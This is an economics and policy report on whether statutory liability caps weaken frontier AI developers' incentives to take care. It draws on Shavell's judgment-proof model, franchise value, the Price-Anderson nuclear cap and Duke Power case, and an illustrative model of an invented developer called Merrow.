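# Franchise value as a deterrent: whether liability caps matter when an AI developer could lose its whole business

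## Liability, caps and what a company can lose

A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages a company must pay for one event. Legislatures have set caps for industries, such as nuclear power, whose accidents could cost more than the companies could pay. Some writers on AI policy want a cap for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual objection is that a company has less reason to prevent a disaster if it will never have to pay for all of the damage.

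One reply to that objection is that a company that causes a catastrophe may also lose the profits it has yet to earn, which account for much of a successful company's stock market value. If fear of that loss already makes managers careful, a cap on damages might remove only a small part of their incentive. Whether this is right depends on what a company stands to lose with and without the cap, and the standard economic model of accidents counts that loss too simply for a large company.

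### Liability as a price on harm

Liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused. The payment compensates victims, but economists who study accident law are mostly interested in how the prospect of paying affects behaviour beforehand. Suppose the owners of a chemical plant could buy better valves to reduce leaks that would hurt only the neighbours. If the owners never had to pay for that harm, the valves would look like wasted money. Once they have to pay for the neighbours' losses, they weigh those losses against the price of the valves.

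The valves are an example of care, which means spending, delay or restraint that makes an accident less likely or less severe. Postponing a product and running a plant at half capacity are also forms of care.

The economist Steven Shavell gave this reasoning the form that most later work uses. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, writes x for the cost of care and p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises. With H for the harm an accident would do, the full cost of the risk to everybody is

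x + p(x)H.

The best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −p′(x)H = 1. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes an accident, so it faces the same sum and picks the same level of care out of self-interest. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. If courts set that standard at the best level, the company will meet it because doing so costs less than paying damages.

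Liability is most needed when a company harms third parties, meaning people who are not its customers, suppliers, workers or investors. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the seller has a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits. The neighbours of a chemical plant buy nothing from it, so they can't put the same pressure on its owners.

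### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes that the company can pay. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, so it loses less than the harm it causes. Shavell uses the term this way, though lawyers sometimes reserve it for people who own nothing. If the company has assets of y and the harm H is larger, an accident costs it only y, so it chooses care to minimise x + p(x)y. For example, a company with assets of 20 that may cause harm of 100 takes as much care as if the harm were 20.

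In figures from Shavell's 2005 article, care costs 2.49 and lowers the probability of a harm of 100 from 15 percent to 10 percent. Expected harm drops from 15 to 10, so care is worthwhile for society. But an injurer with assets of 20 can pay at most 20, so care lowers its expected payment only from 3 to 2. The injurer therefore saves the 2.49 and runs the higher risk. Taking care would save the injurer money only if its assets exceeded 49.8.

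The same shortfall also leads people into activities they should avoid. Without care, the risk in this example does expected harm of 15 but costs the injurer only 3. An activity that brings in 5 therefore looks profitable to the injurer, although its expected harm is three times what it earns. In the 1986 article, Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant able to cause billions in losses.

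A negligence rule reduces the problem, because a company that takes proper care is then not liable. In the example, the injurer with assets of 20 would take care, because care costs 2.49 and the expected payment without it is 3. The level of assets at which care becomes worthwhile falls from 49.8 to 16.6. This relies on a court being able to tell afterwards what proper care would have been.

*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002), which builds on earlier work by T. Randolph Beard, examines care that costs money rather than effort. If an accident would take everything a company has, any money it spends on care would have been lost anyway with probability p(x), so a dollar of care effectively costs it 1 − p(x) dollars. This discount can be large enough to make a company with few assets spend too much on care rather than too little. But if the probability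 of an accident is one in a thousand, the discount is a tenth of a cent on the dollar, so it can safely be ignored for rare disasters.

Companies also won't fix the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. A firm with assets of 20 that insured itself against the full liability of 100 would spend four-fifths of the premium on covering debts it would never have paid. Shavell finds that a judgment-proof injurer who is indifferent to risk buys no insurance, and that one who dislikes risk buys none below a certain level of assets. This is why proposals for dealing with judgment-proof companies often make insurance compulsory.

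### Limited liability and statutory caps

Company law also limits what victims can recover. A company is a legal person separate from its owners, and its debts are not theirs. If it owes victims 100 and has 20, the victims can share the 20 (with any other creditors) but ordinarily cannot pursue the shareholders for the other 80. Under this rule, called limited liability, a shareholder's shares can become worthless, but the shareholder ordinarily loses nothing more. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a shareholder, such as a parent company, pay for what the company did. Shavell lists this as a possible remedy for the judgment-proof problem because it puts more assets at stake.

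A statutory cap reduces what a company owes, while limited liability does not. With limited liability alone, a company that owes 100 and has 150 available must pay the full 100. Under a cap of 10, a company owes only 10 for a harm of 100, whether it has 20 in the bank or 2,000. After paying, it owes the victims nothing more and can keep trading under the same owners. Without the cap, a company with 20 must hand over everything it has, and its shareholders may be left with nothing.

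A liability cap does not change the size of the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, makes this point about the US cap on liability for nuclear accidents, which limits compensation without reducing the danger. Victims, their insurers or taxpayers bear whatever the company does not pay.

### Book assets and franchise value

Shavell's model uses a single figure, y, for both the amount that victims can collect and the amount that the injurer can lose. The two amounts are close enough to treat as one for a driver who owns a car and some savings, but they can differ greatly for a publicly traded company.

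Take an invented company, Tarn Chemicals, which has one billion shares that trade at $200 each.

| Tarn Chemicals | $ billion |
|---|---|
| What it owns (plants, stock, cash) | 50 |
| What it owes (loans, unpaid bills) | 30 |
| Net book assets, A | 20 |
| Market value of all its shares | 200 |
| Franchise value, F | 180 |

Net book assets are what a company owns less what it owes, according to its balance sheet. Tarn's are 50 − 30 = 20, but investors value its shares at 200. The difference of 180 is Tarn's franchise value, which rests on expected future profits.

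Investors are willing to pay it because they think Tarn has something its rivals lack, perhaps a patented process or unusually good engineers. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, define franchise value, which banking researchers often call charter value, as the present value of the profits that a firm can expect as a going concern. They count only profit beyond all costs, including the return that investors require on their capital. If investors expect Tarn to earn $14.4 billion a year of such profit indefinitely, and discount future money at 8 percent a year, that stream is worth 14.4 / 0.08 = $180 billion today. Almost none of it appears in the accounts. *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024), an Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, notes that banks' franchise value also goes unrecorded.

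To measure franchise value, Demsetz and colleagues would ideally subtract the cost of rebuilding a firm from its market value. Since nobody can observe either number directly, they add the market value of the firm's shares to its recorded debts and subtract its recorded assets. For Tarn this gives $200 + $30 − $50, which is $180 again. Accountants record goodwill as an asset when one company buys another for more than its book value. Demsetz and colleagues leave it out of the assets they subtract because it is itself franchise value, though Tarn has none. The estimate also changes with investors' opinion of the firm. If they become less enthusiastic and the value of Tarn's shares falls to $150, its franchise value falls to $130, even though it still has all its plants.

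A company's total value is its net book assets plus its franchise value, V = A + F. Tarn's total value is $200 billion, and limited liability makes this the most its shareholders can lose. In an equity wipe-out, shareholders lose their whole stake, whether or not the business carries on under new owners. Tarn's shareholders would lose $200 billion whether its plants closed for good or its creditors took them over and ran them at a profit.

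Suppose that Tarn, in this model, could cause a harm of $100 billion. If y means net book assets, Tarn is judgment-proof and treats the harm as $20 billion. If y means total value, Tarn bears the full $100 billion, provided that lenders or new shareholders will advance the missing $80 billion against its future profits. Its share price would then fall by about half, so its owners would have a full incentive to take care. For a harm of $1,000 billion, Tarn is judgment-proof under either definition, but its shareholders have $20 billion at stake under the first and $200 billion under the second. A precaution that made the accident five percentage points less likely would be worth $1 billion and $10 billion to them, respectively.

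In a footnote to the 2005 article, Shavell says that an injurer who could also lose the money gained from the activity would weigh assets plus gain, y + g, instead of y alone, and would generally take more care. The main model omits this gain because it deals with individuals, whose gain is often not money (the pleasure of driving to see a film, for instance). The footnote adds that for firms the gain generally is money. Here g is the gain from one activity, not decades of expected profit, so it is much smaller than franchise value, but the prospect of losing either gives a firm more reason to take care.

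### The familiar defence of caps

People who defend caps often answer the charge that caps make companies careless by pointing to insolvency. They argue that a company can't pay more than it has, so a law that excuses it from doing so changes nothing and can't make it less careful. The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body, lists bankruptcy as an existing limit on liability, alongside the limits for oil spills and medical malpractice. The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning about compensation in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), where it upheld a $560 million cap on damages for a nuclear accident, since a utility's own money might run out early.

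Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the argument to AI. Trout proposes that developers of frontier models alone should be liable for catastrophes, regardless of fault, up to a cap. Trout answers the worry that a cap invites carelessness by arguing that solvency already limits liability in practice. Trout would also set the cap well above what developers could be expected to pay from their own resources and require them to insure up to it, which would leave them with more at stake than they have now. Without those two requirements, the solvency argument offers no such protection and would excuse a low cap.

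That version depends on how it measures what a company has. Suppose a legislature caps Tarn's liability at $20 billion, exactly its net book assets. Judged by the balance sheet, the cap changes nothing. But an uncapped claim for $1,000 billion would cost Tarn's shareholders their entire $200 billion, while capped damages would cost them $20 billion. If damages are the only threat to the other $180 billion, the cap removes nine-tenths of the shareholders' potential loss. If the disaster would ruin the business anyway, because customers leave or regulators close the plants, the $180 billion is lost with or without a cap, and shareholders have almost as much reason for care as before. The size of a company's franchise value doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Judging whether a cap matters for an AI developer whose value lies largely in future profits requires estimating how much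 less it could lose with a cap than without one.

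## The argument that a cap matters little

A stronger defence of caps than the appeal to insolvency counts everything that a company's owners could lose, including profits the company has yet to earn. Applied to an AI developer, it has five steps:

1. Owners care about the developer's total value, and managers run the business with that value in mind.
2. Most of the total is franchise value.
3. A catastrophe would destroy the franchise value, either by bankrupting the developer or by costing it customers, licences and public trust.
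4. Owners would therefore lose nearly everything with or without a cap.
5. So a cap barely changes how much care the developer takes.

For example, if a disaster by itself destroyed Tarn's franchise value, a $10 billion cap would save the owners at most $10 billion. Nearly every precaution worth taking without the cap would still be worth taking with it.

Managers may not act on the fear of losing the whole business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites sociological research in which managers often resisted safety spending that cut into profits. Managers also tend to hold their posts for only a few years, so a very rare accident will probably happen after they leave. If the fear of losing the business does deter risk-taking, banks with valuable franchises should take fewer risks, and banking research can test this. Studies of changes in liability law offer a second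 test. If companies with much to lose became more careful once the law made them liable, then the fear of losing future profits had not made them careful enough on its own.

A developer's accounts and the price investors pay for its shares together show roughly how much of its value is franchise value. It is harder to know whether a catastrophe would destroy that value, since no AI developer has yet caused an accident on the scale of a reactor meltdown. The evidence has to come from bankruptcy law, which determines who ends up with a business that cannot pay its debts, and from share prices after industrial disasters, which show how much value companies lost beyond the damages they paid.

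The third step also counts bankruptcy as a way of losing the franchise, but a low enough cap would prevent a bankruptcy caused by damages. The conclusion therefore follows only if the company's ruin comes from something other than damages, such as a boycott, a government ban or the destruction of its own property.

### The nuclear cap

A version of this reasoning reached the US Supreme Court in *Duke Power* (1978), a lawsuit over the cap on liability for nuclear accidents. Congress created that cap in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after companies said they would not build reactors without one. The original limit was $560 million, made up of $60 million in private insurance and $500 million from the government. At oral argument, a lawyer challenging the Act said that Senator Anderson, one of its two namesakes, had picked a figure that "would not scare the country to death".

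The limit has grown since then. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the layers come to $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge the law allows. In return for the limit, reactor owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

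Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage above the limit. According to press reports, the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $90 billion in harm to the public. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion.

Because reactor owners share the bill, the company that causes an accident pays very little of it. Suppose a company's only reactor did $15.5 billion of damage. The company would owe $158 million, about 1 percent of the total, and the owners of the country's other reactors would owe the same amount for each reactor. Insurance costs little too. The average annual premium in 2025 for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory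 Commission, which licenses American reactors. If reactor owners are careful, liability to the public can't be the main reason.

### Duke Power and the fear of bankruptcy

In 1973, people who lived near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to have the cap on nuclear liability declared unconstitutional. Federal district judge James McMillan ruled for them in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). A government study had estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $14 billion in property damage, 25 times the cap. It put the chance of such an accident at one in a billion per reactor each year, but the residents' witnesses thought the study far too optimistic. McMillan declined to set odds and found only that the danger of an accident exceeding the cap was real.

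McMillan rejected the cap partly because it "tends to encourage irresponsibility in matters of safety and environmental protection". The judge accepted that a meltdown would be "a devastating blow to the treasuries of even the largest power companies", but thought that a low limit on what a company owed the public would still tend to reduce the steps it took to protect people.

The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in June 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, answered the charge that the cap encouraged irresponsibility by first pointing to licensing, as Solicitor General Wade McCree had done for the government at oral argument. A company had to pass a detailed government review before building a reactor and another before running it, and the cap weakened neither. Burger added that the utility itself might suffer the largest damages in an accident, and that the risk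 of financial loss and possible bankruptcy was "in itself no small incentive" to avoid reckless conduct.

That passage gives the argument some legal authority, but it doesn't show that the cap made little difference. McMillan and Burger agreed that an accident could ruin a utility. McMillan's complaint was that the utility would have been more careful still without the cap. Burger did not show otherwise, since the fear of ruin could be a strong incentive even if the cap had weakened it. He didn't need to, because the Court was deciding whether Congress had acted irrationally, a test that most economic laws pass. Neither judge estimated how much the cap reduced the incentive. The Court also relied on the government's review of reactors, so anyone who cites *Duke Power* in favour of a cap for AI developers should also ask whether a government agency reviews their models as strictly.

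The figures in the case lend the argument some support. One of the two plants, McGuire, had two reactors and reportedly cost about $1 billion, so a meltdown could have destroyed at least $500 million of Duke's own property. Duke would have contributed at most $5 million to the victims' compensation for each reactor it operated. William Schultz, the residents' lawyer, told the justices that $560 million was "very close to what Duke Power has". He presumably meant after debts, since McGuire alone cost nearly twice that. If so, losing one reactor would have nearly wiped out Duke's equity, leaving little for a cap to protect. Schultz's figure is a rough estimate from an opponent of the company, and the comparison leaves out any insurance on the plant and anything Duke might have recovered by charging more for electricity.

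Companies that made reactors were in a different position from those that ran them. When a justice raised the familiar point about insolvency, Schultz replied that without the Act victims could also sue Westinghouse, which had made Duke's reactors. The cap covered Westinghouse too. Westinghouse had billions of dollars in assets and would not have lost any of them in the accident itself. It might have lost orders for new reactors, but it had other businesses, and lawsuits were probably the greater threat.

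Testimony from before the Act supports the same conclusion. According to McMillan's ruling, Francis McCune, a vice president of General Electric, told Congress that without new legislation he would have to recommend stopping work on the company's Dresden nuclear plant. General Electric was a large company with a great deal to lose, but if its managers had believed a nuclear accident would ruin it regardless of any cap, they would have had no reason to insist on one. They evidently thought that lawsuits might destroy the rest of the business after an accident it could otherwise survive.

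In 1979, the year after *Duke Power*, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the cap. The owner's fear of loss had not prevented the accident, though a single accident can't show whether the cap made it more likely. The NRC, concerned that reactor owners might be unable to pay to clean up their own sites, then began to require insurance for this, now at least $1.06 billion per site. The rule makes a clean-up more certain, but an insurer now bears some of the loss that Burger expected to keep utilities careful.

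### Trout's two papers on AI

Trout's 2024 paper, which defends a high liability cap for AI developers combined with compulsory insurance, relies on solvency rather than future profits. It also suggests that raising liability beyond a certain level would achieve little. Trout thinks spending to prevent rare, enormous disasters is probably "inelastic", meaning that it responds only weakly to the size of the penalty. Raising the cap much above, say, $200 billion would therefore lead developers to do less, without making what they do any safer.

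Trout gives $200 billion as an example and does not calculate it. It is about twelve times the present nuclear cap, so it does not support a low one. A developer can also take care by doing less, such as by postponing a dangerous model. If unlimited liability would cause such delays, a $200 billion cap does reduce care. Trout argues that this is acceptable because AI may bring large benefits to people other than its developers, and because insurance premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

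By the time of the 2025 paper, Trout worked at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in the new AI insurance market. The company did not fund the research, but the paper recommends that governments make AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes, so Trout's employer has an interest in the subject.

Trout asks in this paper whether developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The largest technology companies could easily pay it, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors, but many other startups could not pay. Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the industry's main problem, and says this was surprising because the 2024 paper had treated it as the main one.

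Part of the explanation is that the standard model of a judgment-proof company counts only the money it has now. It "completely ignores future profit flows", Trout writes, along with anything else that people might fear losing. Trout takes the point about profits from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who model companies that want to survive so that they can keep earning. Trout then asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would behave very differently if each company had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout's gut feeling is that they would not, even if the sum were $80 billion.

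Many readers will feel the same, but could do so for opposite reasons. Perhaps the founders already have so much to lose that another $20 billion makes no difference to them. That would support the argument that a cap matters little. Or perhaps they give little thought to what they would lose in a disaster, because they are busy trying to beat their rivals or are sure that no disaster will happen. A cap would change little in that case too, but only because the threat of losing the business wasn't making them careful. The thought experiment doesn't show which explanation is true. It also adds to a company's cash, whereas a cap limits what a catastrophe could cost its owners in damages.

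Trout is closer to the second view, and never argues that franchise value makes AI developers safe. Much of the paper is about other reasons to expect developers to take too little care. Developers are racing for market share, and work to prevent a very rare disaster usually doesn't win customers the way a more reliable product does. A startup spending its investors' money quickly has more reason to fear falling behind than being sued. Rivals can copy the results of safety research, so the developer that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Trout also expects founders in a young industry to be overconfident.

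Some of these pressures bear on the claim that a catastrophe would destroy a developer's franchise value. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could turn the public against the whole industry, as the original accident turned it against nuclear power. If so, the developer responsible might well lose its future profits, but much of the total loss would fall on its competitors, and it has no financial reason to prevent that part. A careful developer could also lose its franchise through someone else's mistake, which reduces what it gains from being careful. Governments might rescue a developer they considered vital to the economy or national security, and its owners could then keep much of what the argument assumes they would lose. Trout points out that a rescue and a regulatory backlash are partly alternatives, so expecting one is a reason to expect less of the other.

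The argument is also weaker for AI developers than Burger's was for nuclear utilities, because a disaster caused with an AI model may not damage the developer's own property. A meltdown wrecks the reactor, so the utility loses its most expensive property whatever the courts decide. If someone used an AI model to attack a power grid, the model and the data centres it ran on would still work. The developer would keep most of its ability to earn money unless customers, investors or governments turned against it.

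## How much of the loss a cap removes

How much a cap matters depends on how the damages compare with what a developer loses when customers, investors or governments turn against it. A small illustrative model, created for this report with invented numbers, makes the comparison exact.

### What the owners lose

Merrow is an imaginary AI developer with net book assets, A, of $20 billion and franchise value, F, of $480 billion. Its total value, V, is $500 billion. Suppose one of its AI models causes an accident that does harm H to third parties.

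The accident drives away some customers and perhaps costs Merrow a licence or two. This destroys a fraction of its franchise value whatever damages it pays. That fraction is the franchise loss share, written φ (the Greek letter phi). What remains of the company is its surviving value:

R = A + (1 − φ)F.

Damages have to come out of R, because limited liability protects everything else the owners have. Without a cap, Merrow pays either the full harm or its whole surviving value, whichever is smaller. The owners therefore lose

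φF + min(H, R),

where "min" means the smallest of the amounts in brackets. A cap of K puts one more limit on the damages, so the loss becomes

φF + min(H, K, R).

The first term, φF, is the same in both cases. If K is at least as large as min(H, R), the cap changes nothing, because Merrow would not have paid more than K anyway. A lower cap saves the owners min(H, R) − K.

In the table, the cap is $20 billion, the same as Merrow's net book assets. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

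| Harm, H | Franchise loss share, φ | Loss without cap | Loss with cap | Removed by cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 260 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 500 | 476 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 340 | 260 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 500 | 476 | 24 |

When the harm is 1,000, the owners lose all 500 without a cap, since the victims take whatever value remains after customers leave. With the cap, the owners keep any franchise value that survives. The cap removes 96 percent of their loss if no customers leave, 48 percent if the accident destroys half of the franchise, and 5 percent if it destroys nearly all of it. The cap removes less than a tenth of the loss only if φ is about 0.9 or more. Share prices after past disasters give some idea of how realistic such a high φ is.

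Merrow can pay for a harm of 100 in full unless it has lost most of its franchise. The cap therefore saves the owners 80 whether φ is 0 or 0.5. That is four-fifths of what they would lose without the cap when φ is 0, but less than a quarter when φ is 0.5, because losing half of the franchise costs them another 240.

### From losses to care

A cap that halves the owners' loss need not halve their care. The effect depends on how much safety money can buy. Suppose that if Merrow spends x a year on care, the probability of the accident in that year is

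p₀e^(−x/k).

Here p₀ is the probability with no care, and k measures how expensive safety is. Let p₀ be 1 percent and k be 0.1, or $100 million. Each $69 million Merrow spends on safety then halves the risk.

As in Shavell's model, owners who would lose L in the accident keep spending until another dollar of care reduces their expected loss by exactly a dollar. If p is the probability at that point, another dollar reduces the expected loss by pL/k, so pL/k = 1 and

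p = k/L.

The probability that the owners choose is therefore inversely proportional to what they would lose. If L is below 10, even the first dollar of care isn't worth spending, and the probability stays at 1 percent. The results for a harm of 1,000 are as follows.

| Owners' loss, L ($ billion) | When it applies | Accident probability per year | Spending on care ($ million a year) | Expected harm ($ million a year) |
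|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cap, φ = 0 | 0.5% | 69 | 5,000 |
| 260 | Cap, φ = 0.5 | 0.038% | 326 | 385 |
| 476 | Cap, φ = 0.95 | 0.021% | 386 | 210 |
| 500 | No cap | 0.02% | 391 | 200 |
| 1,000 | Owners bear the whole harm | 0.01% | 461 | 100 |

If no customers leave, the cap makes the accident 25 times as likely. If the developer loses half of its franchise value, the cap nearly doubles the risk. If it loses 95% (φ = 0.95), the cap raises the risk by only 5%.

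Adding spending on care to expected harm gives the full cost of the risk to society. The cap raises that cost by about $4.5 billion a year at φ = 0, by $119 million at φ = 0.5 and by $5 million at φ = 0.95. These figures are more favorable to caps than the table of losses is. A company that expects to lose half of its franchise already takes most of the precautions worth taking, and the cap discourages only the last and least productive ones. Still, the cap nearly doubles the risk of a trillion-dollar accident, which is a lot to accept for a saving of $65 million a year on care.

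Trout suggested in 2024 that spending to prevent rare disasters responds only weakly to the size of the penalty. Merrow's spending follows this pattern, rising less than sixfold when its owners' loss rises 25-fold, from 20 to 500. But the risk falls by 96 percent, so a higher penalty can add a lot of safety even when spending responds weakly. This result depends on the assumption that each further $69 million of spending halves the remaining risk. If some risk remained no matter how much Merrow spent, larger penalties would achieve less.

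### Why a valuable franchise can make a cap matter more

As with Tarn Chemicals, a cap equal to net book assets protects whatever franchise value survives the accident, even though it looks harmless on the balance sheet. The more valuable the franchise, the more the cap protects, unless the accident destroys all of it. If Merrow's franchise were worth 980 instead of 480 and the accident destroyed half of it, the cap would save the owners 490 instead of 240.

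All this assumes that a company can pay victims out of profits it has yet to earn. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) makes the same assumption. In its model, a company goes bankrupt only when damages exceed the market value of all its shares. Below that point, the shareholders put in the cash or the company raises it by selling new shares. The accidents in the model resemble chemical spills rather than explosions. They leave the company's equipment intact and its customers loyal, so φ is zero and damages are the owners' only loss. Whether real victims could collect from a company's franchise value in this way depends on bankruptcy law.

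Companies can also move value out of victims' reach before anything goes wrong. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that when the U.S. Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that owned one ship each, so that a spill could cost them only that ship. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991, though much of the increase may have come before the Act.

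Merrow might do something similar by running its riskiest models through a subsidiary with assets of 20. If courts treated the subsidiary as legally separate and customers stayed, the owners would lose 20 with or without a cap. The cap would make no difference, but only because Merrow had already escaped most of its liability, and the fear of losing its franchise would give it no reason to take care.

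### A low cap prevents the bankruptcy

A low cap makes it almost impossible for damages to bankrupt Merrow. With a cap of 20, Merrow owes only 20 for a harm of 1,000. After paying, it is still worth 480 if its customers stay, or 240 if it loses half of its franchise. Damages of 20 can bankrupt it only if the accident has already destroyed the entire franchise, leaving only the net book assets. Apart from the 20, the owners' only reason to take care under such a cap is φF, the loss of customers, licences and trust.

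A panic could still ruin a company that is worth far more than it owes. Trout warns that if OpenAI suddenly owed $20 billion, its investors might rush to sell their shares instead of supplying the money, and it could soon be bankrupt. The model treats such a panic as a high φ, because the investors themselves would be destroying the franchise value. But they have little reason to abandon a business worth $480 billion over a $20 billion debt, unless they also expect its customers to leave.

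The claim that a cap barely matters is much easier to defend for a cap of 200 than for one of 20. With a cap of 200, Merrow's owners would lose 200 at φ = 0 and 440 at φ = 0.5. At φ = 0.95 they would lose everything, as they would without a cap, because the surviving value of 44 is less than the cap. At φ = 0.5, the yearly probability of the accident is 0.023 percent, against 0.02 percent without a cap.

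### Harm beyond the company's value

Merrow's owners can lose at most 500, even if the company is ruined. They lose the same amount whether the harm is 1,000 or 10,000, so they spend the same $391 million a year to prevent either. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would make the larger accident ten times rarer than the smaller one. Once an accident is bad enough to ruin the company, neither its franchise value nor unlimited liability gives the owners a reason to stop it from becoming ten times worse.

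This is a particular problem for care that makes accidents less severe rather than less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, use the example of a ship's lifeboats, which save many of the people on board after a shipwreck. They treat a legal cap and a shortage of assets as the same thing, a ceiling on what the injurer pays. If the harm would exceed the ceiling even with lifeboats, the lifeboats cost the shipowner money without reducing the owner's liability. The owner therefore provides either the best level of such protection or none.

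Suppose Merrow could maintain a containment system for $50 million a year that would reduce the harm from 1,000 to 400. A company that bore all the harm would then spend $369 million a year on prevention instead of $461 million, with the same expected harm of $100 million. This would benefit society, because it would save $92 million a year for $50 million. For Merrow's owners, without a cap and with φ = 0, the system would reduce the loss only from 500 to 400. They would save $22 million a year on prevention, so they would leave the system out. With a cap of 20, the system would save them nothing.

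Merrow could pay $400 million in full, but it still chooses to risk a harm it could not pay for. It then spends $391 million on preventing the accident, more than the $369 million that would be best with the system in place. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found the same combination in their general model. An injurer who does nothing to limit the damage may try too hard to prevent the accident, because the accident would then cost more.

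A cap makes the owners indifferent to the severity of an accident at a lower level of harm. With φ = 0 and no cap, each extra dollar of harm costs them a dollar until the harm reaches 500. With a cap of 20, extra harm costs them nothing after the first 20. If φ is 0.95, their liability stops rising at 44 even without the cap, so the cap changes less, but only because liability already gave them so little reason to limit the harm. A worse accident might also drive away more customers, which would give them some more reason to limit the harm until the franchise was gone.

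Less liability can sometimes lower the total cost to society. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, report that the economists Boyd and Ingberman proposed paying victims less than their full losses when care affects only the severity of harm. If Merrow had to pay half of any harm, it would owe 500 without the containment system and 200 with it. The system would save Merrow $92 million a year, so Merrow would buy it. The total cost, including care, would be about $550 million a year, compared with $591 million under full liability. A cap works differently, since a company that has reached it pays nothing for further harm.

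In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) find that when care limits only the severity of harm, it can be best in their model to ban the activity for people who couldn't pay for the harm.

### Debt, delay and doubt about fault

The model includes only Merrow's shareholders, but real companies also have lenders. If Merrow borrowed 100 and paid it out to the shareholders, their shares would be worth 400, which is the most they could then lose in an accident. If the accident destroyed 95 percent of the franchise, Merrow couldn't repay its lenders even if it owed the victims nothing. The shares would be worthless with or without the cap, so the cap would only leave more for the lenders.

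Lawsuits take years, while customers can leave at once. At a discount rate of 8 percent, damages of 500 paid in ten years are worth about 232 today, unless the courts add interest. Delay therefore shrinks the part of the loss that a cap affects but does not change φF, so the cap matters less to a company that expects to lose customers.

Doubt about whether a court will hold the company liable has a similar effect. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a chance of escaping liability reduces expected damages in proportion, whereas a cap removes only the part above a ceiling. Suppose Merrow has an even chance of escaping liability for a harm of 1,000 that destroys half of its franchise. Its owners' expected loss in an accident is 370 without the cap and 250 with it. The cap removes about a third of the expected loss, compared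 with nearly half when liability is certain.

A negligence rule can instead make a cap more harmful, because a company with enough assets will take full care to avoid liability even if it couldn't pay for the full harm. In an example whose cost of care follows the same pattern as Merrow's, Ganuza and Gomez find that an injurer meets the standard if its assets exceed about 37 percent of the harm. For a harm of 1,000 and φ = 0, the threshold is 368. Without a cap, Merrow is above the threshold and keeps the probability of an accident at the optimal level, 0.01 percent a year. With a cap of 20, it ignores the standard and the probability rises to 0.5 percent, so the cap multiplies the risk by 50 rather than 25.

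Ganuza and Gomez propose a lower standard of care for injurers who can't pay. If courts required only as much care as Merrow would be willing to take under the cap to avoid liability, the probability would fall to about 0.18 percent. Merrow would take more care under this lower standard, though still much less than it would without the cap.

The advantage of a negligence rule may be smaller in practice, because courts can excuse a careless company from paying for an accident that would have happened even if it had been careful. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that in the basic model this removes the extra incentive to meet the standard, and the company takes only as much care as it would under strict liability. Without a cap, Merrow's yearly risk would then return to 0.02 percent.

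The model also treats care as a yearly expense. But taking care can instead mean postponing a product. Delay puts future profits at risk, so it may cost a company more if its franchise is valuable.

### When limited assets encourage care

Limited assets can also lead a company to take more care. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that an injurer who might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little, and that richer injurers aren't always more careful. This is because the discount on care described earlier works like a subsidy from the victims.

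The subsidy is proportional to the probability of the accident, so for Merrow without a cap it is only 0.02 cents on the dollar. Merrow would take too much care against a harm of $1,000 billion only if its total value were within a band about $100 million wide, just above $1,000 billion. At its actual value of $500 billion, the subsidy makes almost no difference. Trout likewise concludes that the subsidy does not help with rare catastrophes.

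Van 't Veld and colleagues doubt that the effect is real even for more common accidents, at least in companies without debt. Such a company would pay spare cash to its shareholders at once to keep it from victims, so every dollar spent on care would cost the shareholders a full dollar. They also show that the subsidy shrinks towards zero as a company reviews its safety spending more often, because an accident is less likely between one review and the next. The first objection applies less to a company that reinvests its profits, but the subsidy is still negligible there when the accident is rare.

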